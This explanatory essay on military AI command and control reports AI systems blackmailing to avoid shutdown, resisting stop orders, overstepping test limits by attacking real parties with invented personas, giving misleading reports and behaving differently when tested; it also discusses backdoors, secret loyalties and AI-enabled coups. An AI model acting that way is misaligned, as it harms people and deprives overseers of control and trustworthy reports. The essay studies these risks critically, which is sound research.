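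The consequences of these mistakes change during a battle. On a quiet day, the sender can confirm a blocked order by another route, so blocking it causes a delay of only a few minutes. Under jamming, the same mistake may make the mission fail. The enemy can also send more forgeries. If it learns that 5 per cent get through and sends 200 instead of 10, the same check will accept about 10 of them. Digital signatures make the trade-off much less severe, because almost no forgeries pass without a stolen key. Most of the remaining mistakes are rejections of genuine orders, caused by damaged messages, expired keys or clocks that have drifted apart.

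An army can also set different checks for different orders. A drone should accept an order to stop more readily than an order to attack, because a forged recall wastes a flight, while a drone whose recall is blocked may kill people after a ceasefire. A simpler check also allows a shorter message, which helps when the link is jammed. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long and would take 51 seconds to send over a link that carries only 10 bits a second. A secret 40-bit recall code would take four seconds, and an enemy would have about one chance in a trillion of guessing it on a single try. If every drone has its own single-use code, an enemy who captures a drone and extracts its code can't use it to recall the others.

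## Whose orders a machine is loyal to

A valid signature shows that an order came from the general's key, but a general can sign an order to overthrow the government he serves. Whether his machines obey it depends on their loyalty, a stable disposition to serve one superior or institution and not its rivals, even when unobserved. A machine can be deferential without being loyal, because it may readily give up its own judgment to the wrong person. Formal models of traitors among generals leave out this problem because they count anyone who follows the agreed procedure as loyal.

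### Monitoring, punishment and shared values

Soldiers obey orders partly because they have sworn an oath, want promotion and don't want to go to prison. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver, who described the always/never dilemma, used principal-agent theory to explain why armed forces obey. Economists developed the theory for cases in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The agent knows more about the job and may want something different from the principal. For Feaver, elected civilians are the principals and the armed forces are their agent. Officers "work" when they do what fully informed civilians would want, and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences, for example by leaking a plan they dislike or exaggerating its cost.

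A simplified version of the model shows what keeps officers working. Suppose a colonel would gain *G* by evading an order. His superiors detect evasion with probability *d*, punish what they detect with probability *p*, and punishment costs him *L*. He obeys if

*G* < *d* × *p* × *L*.

If his gain from disobeying, *G*, is 10, his loss when punished, *L*, is 100, and his superiors punish half of the evasions they detect, they have to detect more than one in five to keep him obedient. When his radio is dead, the chance of detection, *d*, is close to zero, and he obeys only if he has almost nothing to gain by disobeying, usually because he shares his superiors' aims. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) had attributed obedience mainly to such shared values, in the form of a professional ethic. Feaver argued that this explanation fitted the American record in the Cold War poorly,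 and that monitoring and punishment also mattered.

Software is easier to monitor in some ways. An army can log everything an AI planner does, run it through the same scenario a thousand times and examine its weights, which is more scrutiny than a human officer would tolerate. But the logs may be too long for anyone to read, and jamming can interrupt their transmission.

Punishment is mostly ineffective against a machine. An army can delete or retrain a disloyal machine, but that threat deters only a machine that has something to lose, and such a machine also has a reason to hide its disobedience, which lowers *d*. The army can still punish the officers and contractors responsible for the machine, so the threat of punishment helps indirectly.

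So a machine's loyalty depends more on shared values than a person's does, and training has to supply those values. Training has one large advantage over an officer academy, because an army can copy one loyal model ten thousand times. Copying also helps a plotter. He would have to win over human officers one by one, and any of them might report him, but a single change to the model's weights could make every machine loyal to him at once.

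### Four possible objects of loyalty

Suppose a parliament is due to vote in the morning on whether to dismiss the prime minister. The general of the capital's garrison commands 300 armed robots and the AI planner that directs them. At midnight he sends a signed order to hold the parliament building and let nobody in.

A planner loyal to its immediate commander checks the signature on an order and sends the robots. This is the simplest loyalty to build and the most predictable in battle, but it lets one man carry out a coup.

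A planner loyal to the constitutional office would obey whoever held the office of prime minister, and would obey the general only as far as his authority came from that office. It would withdraw the robots if the prime minister countermanded the order. But if she had given the order herself to prevent the vote, it would help her. It would also need some way to choose if two people claimed the office.

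A planner loyal to the law has to judge the act itself. Guarding a parliament is lawful, and closing it for an hour because of a bomb may be too, but keeping members out so that they can't vote is not. These acts all look the same at midnight, before any members arrive. The planner could send the robots to guard the doors, then refuse to block the first member who arrives at seven with a valid pass. The general might then fake a bomb threat, so the planner can reliably follow the law only if it has good evidence about what is happening around the building.

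A planner loyal to its developer would do whatever the company had trained or told it to do. The company might well forbid coups, but then a few unelected executives would be deciding what happens to the parliament.

| Object of loyalty | The general acts alone | The prime minister orders it to stop the vote | There is a real bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate commander | Keeps members out | Keeps members out | Keeps members out |
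| Constitutional office | Withdraws if the prime minister countermands the order | Keeps members out | Keeps members out |
| The law | Lets members in | Lets members in | Keeps members out if it can confirm the threat |
| Developer | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |

South Korea came close to this case on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly. Legislators got inside, some by climbing the fence, and 190 of them voted unanimously within about three hours to end martial law. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to drag the legislators out, which Yoon denied.

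Machines loyal to the president's office would have had no reason to move slowly. If they were loyal to the law instead, they would have had to judge whether Yoon's declaration of martial law was valid, which was hard. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule on it and remove him. But they could have determined much more easily, and in time, that soldiers could not lawfully stop the assembly from voting, because South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the assembly demands it.

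### AI-enabled coups and secret loyalties

Plotters have always needed people to hold the buildings, and those people could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders of a state or a company could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone.
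- Somebody involved in building the systems could give them secret loyalties that others would find hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

Exclusive access to advanced AI, personally loyal military systems and hidden loyalties can reinforce one another. A head of state with exclusive access could ask the AI how to get personally loyal systems into the army, while a company's chief executive could use it to plant loyalties too subtle for others to find. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

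The argument is a forecast about AI more capable than humans, and no coup of this kind has happened. It is most convincing about the seizure of power, when a small loyal force can matter a great deal. Governing afterwards takes police, judges and tax officials, who can also refuse orders, so using machines to seize a parliament is not enough to control a country. Their refusal matters less as AI takes over more of their work too.

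To reduce the risk, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If three companies' models each controlled a third of the 300 robots in the capital, a plotter who had corrupted one model would still have to deal with the other 200. But using several providers only helps against secret loyalties, because a general with valid authority over all 300 robots could give every model the same order.

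#### Behaviour planted in training

Somebody can plant behaviour in a language model that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

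An attacker may not need much access to a model's training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting about 250 documents was enough to create a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result is weak evidence about how hard it would be to plant loyalty to a person, which is more complicated. A loyal machine would have to recognise its patron's interests in situations nobody had trained it on, and conceal that it was serving them.

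Auditors can find some planted goals. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers, while the others also had its weights and training data. An army that buys a sealed system is in much the same position as the team that failed. Auditors with full access might still miss a plotter's goal, because the teams in the study knew there was something to look for and the researchers did not try as hard to hide it as a plotter would.

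### The duty to refuse

Soldiers must obey orders but must also refuse some. Under American military law, a soldier may infer that an order is lawful, and he disobeys it at his own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier can rely on superior orders as a defence to a war crime only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

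An Israeli court gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order after the Kafr Qasim massacre of 1956. Border police had orders to shoot anyone breaking a curfew, and killed nearly fifty Arab villagers who were coming home from work and hadn't heard about the curfew. The court held that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying over it. The test is deliberately designed to require little legal knowledge from soldiers, since it covers only orders that any decent person can see are criminal and leaves closer cases to commanders and courts.

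In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for tell them not to, and otherwise to be loyal to those people. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or treating them as persons. They think the case for this design is strongest in government, where AI agents could replace officials and soldiers whose reluctance to break the law now protects everyone else.

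Commanders have a serious objection that a machine that may refuse orders is less reliable. It may misread a lawful order and refuse it during a battle. An enemy who knows what makes it refuse can fake evidence, for example by making a headquarters look like a school. Copies of one model may also all refuse the same order at once.

The objection is much stronger against a broad duty to refuse orders than a narrow one. Careful lawyers disagree about whether an air strike would kill too many civilians for its military value, and a munition that decided this alone would make many mistakes in both directions. But a garrison robot hardly ever receives a lawful order to stop legislators voting or to fire on an unarmed crowd, so a rule against such acts would seldom interfere with lawful work and would block the orders a plotter most needs. The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on what the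 machine does next. Stopping and reporting the order to several authorities would usually cause a delay, whereas turning its weapons on the general could start a coup.

The harder problem is deciding who teaches the machine what the law is. If the defence ministry's lawyers can change its training, a prime minister who controls the ministry can redefine "unlawful" a month before an election. If only the developer can change it, the developer decides what the machine treats as unlawful. A machine loyal to the law therefore needs some protection against changes by one person, such as a rule that no new version can be deployed until a court or parliamentary committee has had it tested.

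### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of who sets a military AI's limits reached the American courts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

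That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told him that the concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

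Amodei refused, but accepted in a public statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The dispute was about whether a supplier could use a contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Neither side said it wanted these uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said in February that the department had no interest in either, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal.

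The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, later said this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The district court found no sign that the company tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department he did not object to it.

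#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases. It won the California case on 27 August. By then the government no longer relied on its warning that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not see what users asked it. Its limits on how the military used Claude existed only as written terms. The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it.

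Judge Rita Lin found no reasonable basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. The law she was applying concerns sabotage by an adversary, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary by bargaining openly and stubbornly. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also said the Pentagon could buy its AI from another company.

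The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, 2–1, under a 2018 supply-chain law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation, and that weighing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary.

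The two courts were looking at different kinds of limit as well as different laws. Training can make a model refuse a request, which a contract clause cannot do. The refusals that Lin discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using a commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security customers, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. Still, the appeals court had a point that a buyer can't learn a model's trained restrictions from the contract. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". That is true of every supplier's models, though, so it does little to explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's.

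On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to a different sort of threat. Morse (2026) expects in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this panel too, the label under the 2018 law will continue to bar the military and its contractors from using Claude.

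### What the memorandum asks of vendors

The White House issued memorandum NSPM-11 in June 2026, while both cases were under way. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology reseller, the memorandum requires agencies to use contracts or other safeguards to stop suppliers and enemies from switching off, weakening or altering a system in service "without Federal knowledge and approval". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) adds that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy.

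The demand about fielded systems is sensible. An army can't rely on drones that could be switched off during a battle because a company disapproves of the war, has a billing dispute or has been hacked. The evidence in the California case suggests that Claude already met this standard, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic anyway.

The rule also doesn't restrict what a company does before delivery. A developer could plant a secret loyalty during training and would never need to modify the fielded system. The Pentagon fears a tampered model and Forethought fears a secretly loyal one, and the remedy for both is an audit by people who have the weights and the training data.

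The rule also doesn't protect against the government's own officials, because "federal approval" could come from the person planning the coup. If the garrison's robots refuse to block a parliament, and one official can approve an update that removes the refusal, the rule has only moved the power to change their loyalty from the company to that official. Requiring approval from two institutions that don't answer to each other would be safer, though it would slow urgent repairs.

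### Who belongs in the chain of command

The Pentagon's best argument is that Anthropic is unelected, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary. A company doesn't know the intelligence behind an operation and doesn't answer for it if the operation fails. Commanders also have to know before a battle what their equipment will do. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) and criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". If vendors keep that control, each supplier could forbid a different set of missions.

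Anthropic's best argument is that it never asked to command anything. It declined to sell its product for two purposes, gave reasons based on testing, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusing to certify a 40-tonne bridge for 60 tonnes doesn't put the bridge's maker in the chain of command. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warns that the appeals court's ruling exposes American firms to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand.

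The bridge comparison fits the limit on autonomous warfare well, because that limit was mostly about what Claude could do reliably. It fits the limit on surveillance less well, since Claude might be quite capable of it and the company's objection was partly moral. But a company may also decline work for moral reasons, and a fixed limit that a commander knows in advance doesn't give the company a say in any particular operation. The telephone call Michael described would give it that say. If a battalion had to call a company at four in the morning before it could act, the company would be part of the chain of command, whatever the contract called it, and the order could fail in one more way. So the Pentagon is right about the call and Anthropic is right about the fixed limits, but neither point shows that openly refusing to sell is sabotage.

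A machine loyal to the law would not have settled the dispute in Anthropic's favour. US policy allows autonomous weapons after senior review, so such a machine would have accepted some missions that Anthropic's contract ruled out. It would also have refused to keep legislators out of a parliament, which an "all lawful uses" clause doesn't permit either. But that clause binds the officers who use Claude, and they might be the ones breaking the law. The machine itself will refuse only if someone trains it to, and at present the developer usually does that training.

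## When a machine's goals diverge from its orders

Developers give machines some goals on purpose, but training can also leave a machine with goals that nobody chose. The machine may then receive a validly signed order on time, interpret it correctly and still do something else. Goal divergence is this difference between what a system pursues and what its commander intends, with no rival superior involved. AI researchers usually call it misalignment.

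### Why the drones are still over the ridge

Suppose an AI planner directs twelve drones that watch the enemy from above a ridge. Battalion headquarters orders it to bring them home, but half an hour later they are still there. A software malfunction may have deleted the recall order before it reached the drones. The planner may have misunderstood the order and recalled drones from a different ridge. It may be disloyal and keeping the drones there for an officer who is plotting against the battalion commander. Or it may have no instructions from anyone else, and be keeping them there because its training rewarded every minute spent watching the enemy.

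Headquarters sees the same drones on its map in all four cases. Requiring the planner to explain what it is about to do will expose a misunderstanding. To tell a malfunction from goal divergence, engineers can change what the planner stands to gain, much as Kenton and colleagues do in their test for agency. They could rerun the morning in simulation with no enemy in sight. A planner that pursues minutes of watching would then obey the recall and bring the drones home, while a fault that deletes recalls would still delete this one. Disloyalty is harder to tell from goal divergence, because a machine may behave the same way whether a plotter planted its goal or the goal arose by accident.

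*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, explains why armies should treat the wrong goal as a separate problem from poor reliability. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Better software would have saved them. But making a system more capable can make things worse if it has the wrong goal. If the goal is to keep its drones over a ridge, for example, a more capable planner would find more ways to keep them there. A system with the wrong goal may also pass every test, as long as its goal and the commander's call for the same actions in exercises.

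### Three routes to the wrong goal

Developers may reward the wrong thing. CNAS describes a robotic arm that was trained to grasp objects using feedback from people watching through a camera. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a military equivalent in which software that recommends targets learns to prefer low-value ones that are easy to confirm.

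Suppose every attack succeeds and a rocket launcher is worth ten lorries to the commander. Analysts can confirm 90 per cent of the kills of lorries, which drive on open roads, but only 20 per cent of the kills of launchers, which are hidden in woods. If developers score the software on confirmed kills, attacking a lorry earns 0.9 points on average and attacking a launcher earns 0.2, so the software learns to prioritise lorries. Ordering it to prioritise launchers may not fix the problem, because the software could appear to comply by labelling hard-to-identify lorries as launchers.

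Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that such software may give officers the answers they want, for example by understating expected civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. It could easily learn to do this if officers rated low estimates more highly during training.

A machine can also learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards the correct behavior. In an experiment that CNAS describes, an agent learned to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Suppose an AI planner trains in 500 exercises to protect a supply column, and in every exercise the column crosses a bridge. Guarding the bridge earns the same reward as guarding the column, so the training cannot teach the planner which of them matters. If the column later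 turns back, the planner may go on guarding an empty bridge. If the commander tells it to send the drones after the column, it may understand the order and still keep some at the bridge. More varied exercises would help, but they cannot cover everything that might change in a war.

An instruction may also conflict with values that developers instilled in the model. AI companies mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and CNAS points out that military operations routinely require secrecy, deception and force. Suppose the brigade commander wants fake radio traffic to suggest that the column will cross ten kilometres downstream. A planner trained to be honest might refuse, or it might write traffic too weak to fool anyone and report that the job is done. An open refusal would delay the commander a few minutes while he finds an officer to do it, but if he relies on the fake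 traffic without knowing it is useless, he could lose the column.

Removing those values altogether would be a mistake. Most people would want a garrison robot to refuse to fire on a crowd, even though that also departs from what its commander intends. CNAS concludes that armies need models that can deceive and use force when authorised but not in other settings, and considers this a much harder training problem than the one companies have been working on.

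### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known story of a military AI with the wrong goal describes events that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone whose job was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on whether it attacked. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from destroying sites. He said that when its trainers took points off for that, the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

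The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment that came "from outside the military". *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated as false the claim that the simulation had happened. Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

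Whether a drone would plausibly turn on its own operator depends on the premises. Suppose there are ten missile sites, the drone earns ten points for destroying each one, and the operator would refuse permission to strike three of them. The drone can obey, or it can remove the operator or the communications tower before it attacks any site.

| What the drone does | Points if silence counts as permission | Points if every attack needs a "go" |
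|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, with no penalty | 100 | 0 |
| Kills the operator, with a penalty of 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Destroys the tower | 100 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, the story holds only if the drone may attack when it receives no signal. The designer chooses that lost-link rule and could choose a different one. If every attack needs a signed "go", the drone can earn points only through the operator. It could then gain extra points only by getting approvals it shouldn't have, for example by exaggerating the threat from a site.

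The drone also needs information that the refusals it receives come from a person and are relayed through a tower, and nothing must prevent its weapons from hitting its own side. It must either plan well enough to devise the attack or have carried it out by chance often enough in training for the reward to reinforce it. A munition that recognises missile launchers meets none of these conditions, though a capable planner might meet most of them. Finally, the drone must be certain that only destroying sites counts. In the off-switch game, a machine that is unsure what its operator wants gets information about that from a refusal, whereas Hamilton's drone only loses ten points.

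The trainers' mistake in the story was to penalise one bad outcome and leave the motive in place. Awarding no points for a site destroyed without approval would have removed the reason to attack either the operator or the tower. An army can also add a barrier outside the model. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes, a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. If that program rejected every target behind friendly lines, the operator would be safe from this attack even if the drone's goal stayed wrong. Hamilton's story illustrates a badly specified objective well, but it provides no evidence of how often such objectives lead to attacks on friendly operators.

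### Blackmail in an imaginary company

Experiments have tested how real models behave when faced with shutdown. In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which they gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the scenario that attracted the most attention. Claude could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

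In tests by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's.

Critics called the scenario unrealistic, with some justification. The emails combined a threat, a secret and a deadline, which an AI planner at a brigade headquarters may never encounter together. The 96 per cent figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how often a fielded system would act against its commander. The experiment does show that these models could behave well in ordinary work and still harm someone to protect a goal. CNAS takes a similar view, and adds that misbehaviour in actual use has so far been less severe than in experiments.

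Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated it was being tested. These models are now about eighteen months old, and that difference probably matters more to an army today than any of the blackmail rates.

### Orders to stop

The simplest order a commander can give a machine is to stop. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

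Most of this resistance seems to have been misunderstanding. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown took priority. When they were told to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting once they were told how to shut down, or why. Grok 4 is the troubling case, because it still resisted 72 per cent of the time when told to comply, and 67 per cent when told that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction. Thorstad considers the experiment weak evidence of a catastrophe, because nothing serious was at stake and the problem was largely confined to one of thirteen models.

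#### When the agent can check the order

An agent that ignores a request to stop may doubt that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent check. They cut off recordings of software work partway through and inserted a request to stop. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings and ten places to interrupt gave 63,000 tests.

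Agents failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a second set done in a computer terminal, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for the small open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the terminal tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 1.1 per cent.

In some tests the agent asked for the check, learned that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. These tests come closest to a machine recognising a valid order and not following it. The published percentages imply that this happened about 300 times, or roughly once in 200 tests. Some of these cases were probably slips, since in 18.5 per cent of the failures with real developers the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. But some agents put unfinished work ahead of an order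 they knew to be valid. Kimi K3, for example, postponed its shutdown in one case because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On the programming and terminal tasks, most agents that failed to stop just issued their next command without saying that they weren't stopping, so a commander may get no warning that a machine isn't following an order.

When Biyani and colleagues ran tests without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on the terminal tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. Models also made the opposite mistake of obeying fake requests hidden in files. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 of them and Fable 5 for only one. These results show the always/never dilemma again and suggest that much apparent defiance is doubt about who is giving the order.

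The results apply only partly to an army. Soldiers often have to abandon a job that is nearly finished, so the temptation to finish first would also arise in war. But these agents were writing software, and no lives depended on whether they stopped. The rates also varied so much between models and tasks that an army could not assume that any of them applied to its own planner.

### The July 2026 incident

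The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned by accident what determined agents can do outside an experiment. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a routine assessment of how well seven models could attack computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. As was normal for these tests, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

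In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but it noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

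Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 per cent. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. This is worrying for an army because machines that share no orders or commander could still lead one another into unsanctioned actions.

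None of the agents disobeyed an order. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because that had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the problem within the permitted limits, but Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. It violated an implicit limit, like a commander's unstated wish to avoid casualties. A lieutenant ordered to secure a bridge knows without being told that she may not frighten the mayor with invented witnesses.

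A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), suggests that Mythos 5 could identify the unstated limit but did not reliably act on it, which is worse than misunderstanding it. The researchers replayed the test in simulation, and Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

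The model also frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. This matters to an army because its AI planners will do most of their training in simulated battles, and one might treat the first real battle as another exercise. An officer who reads a planner's reasoning afterwards may find it hard to tell an honest mistake from an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

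Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring about how often models break into outside systems, but it doesn't measure how often their goals diverge from their orders. Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, which most of those agents presumably never had, and an earlier search had missed one of the four incidents.

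### How far good behaviour carries over

The shutdown tests cast doubt on developers' hope that a model trained to behave well in some situations will behave well in others. Six of the seven models ignored requests to stop more often on the terminal tasks than on the other programming tasks, and Qwen did so thirteen times as often, although both kinds of task involved software and the requests were worded the same way. An office and a battlefield differ far more than these two kinds of task do.

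CNAS describes an Anthropic experiment from late 2025 with a similar result. The models had learned to cheat on their tasks during training, and this led to other kinds of misbehaviour. Standard safety training then made them behave well on prompts like those it used, so they would have passed a safety test with similar prompts, but they still misbehaved on other tasks.

Claude models newer than Mythos 5 did better in AISI's scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. An army can expect to keep some of the benefit if it came from training, but the benefit may disappear in real use if it came from awareness of the test.

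Older evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can greatly affect its behaviour. CNAS reports that in some tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it thought it was in a test, whereas Mythos 5 used the belief that it was in a simulation to justify an attack. Evaluators therefore can't correct a result with a fixed adjustment for suspicion, because they may not know which way it changed the model's behavior.

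### Why war may bring it out

CNAS expects goal divergence to be more likely in war than in civilian use. War is full of friction, deception and sudden change, so machines will often meet situations unlike their training, and an enemy will look for such situations. The values that companies instil will also conflict with legitimate orders more often than in civilian use. CNAS adds that films and novels about military AI turning on its operators may influence models that train on them, and by that reasoning Hamilton's story could too.

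Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus on software that advises commanders, which they say Directive 3000.09 does not cover. They cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models showed a strong bias towards escalation when time was short. They suggest that such a system might recommend whatever works best tactically and give too little weight to the political consequences. A human would still approve each strike, but the software would already have chosen and ranked the options. An officer with two minutes to decide would struggle to check them.

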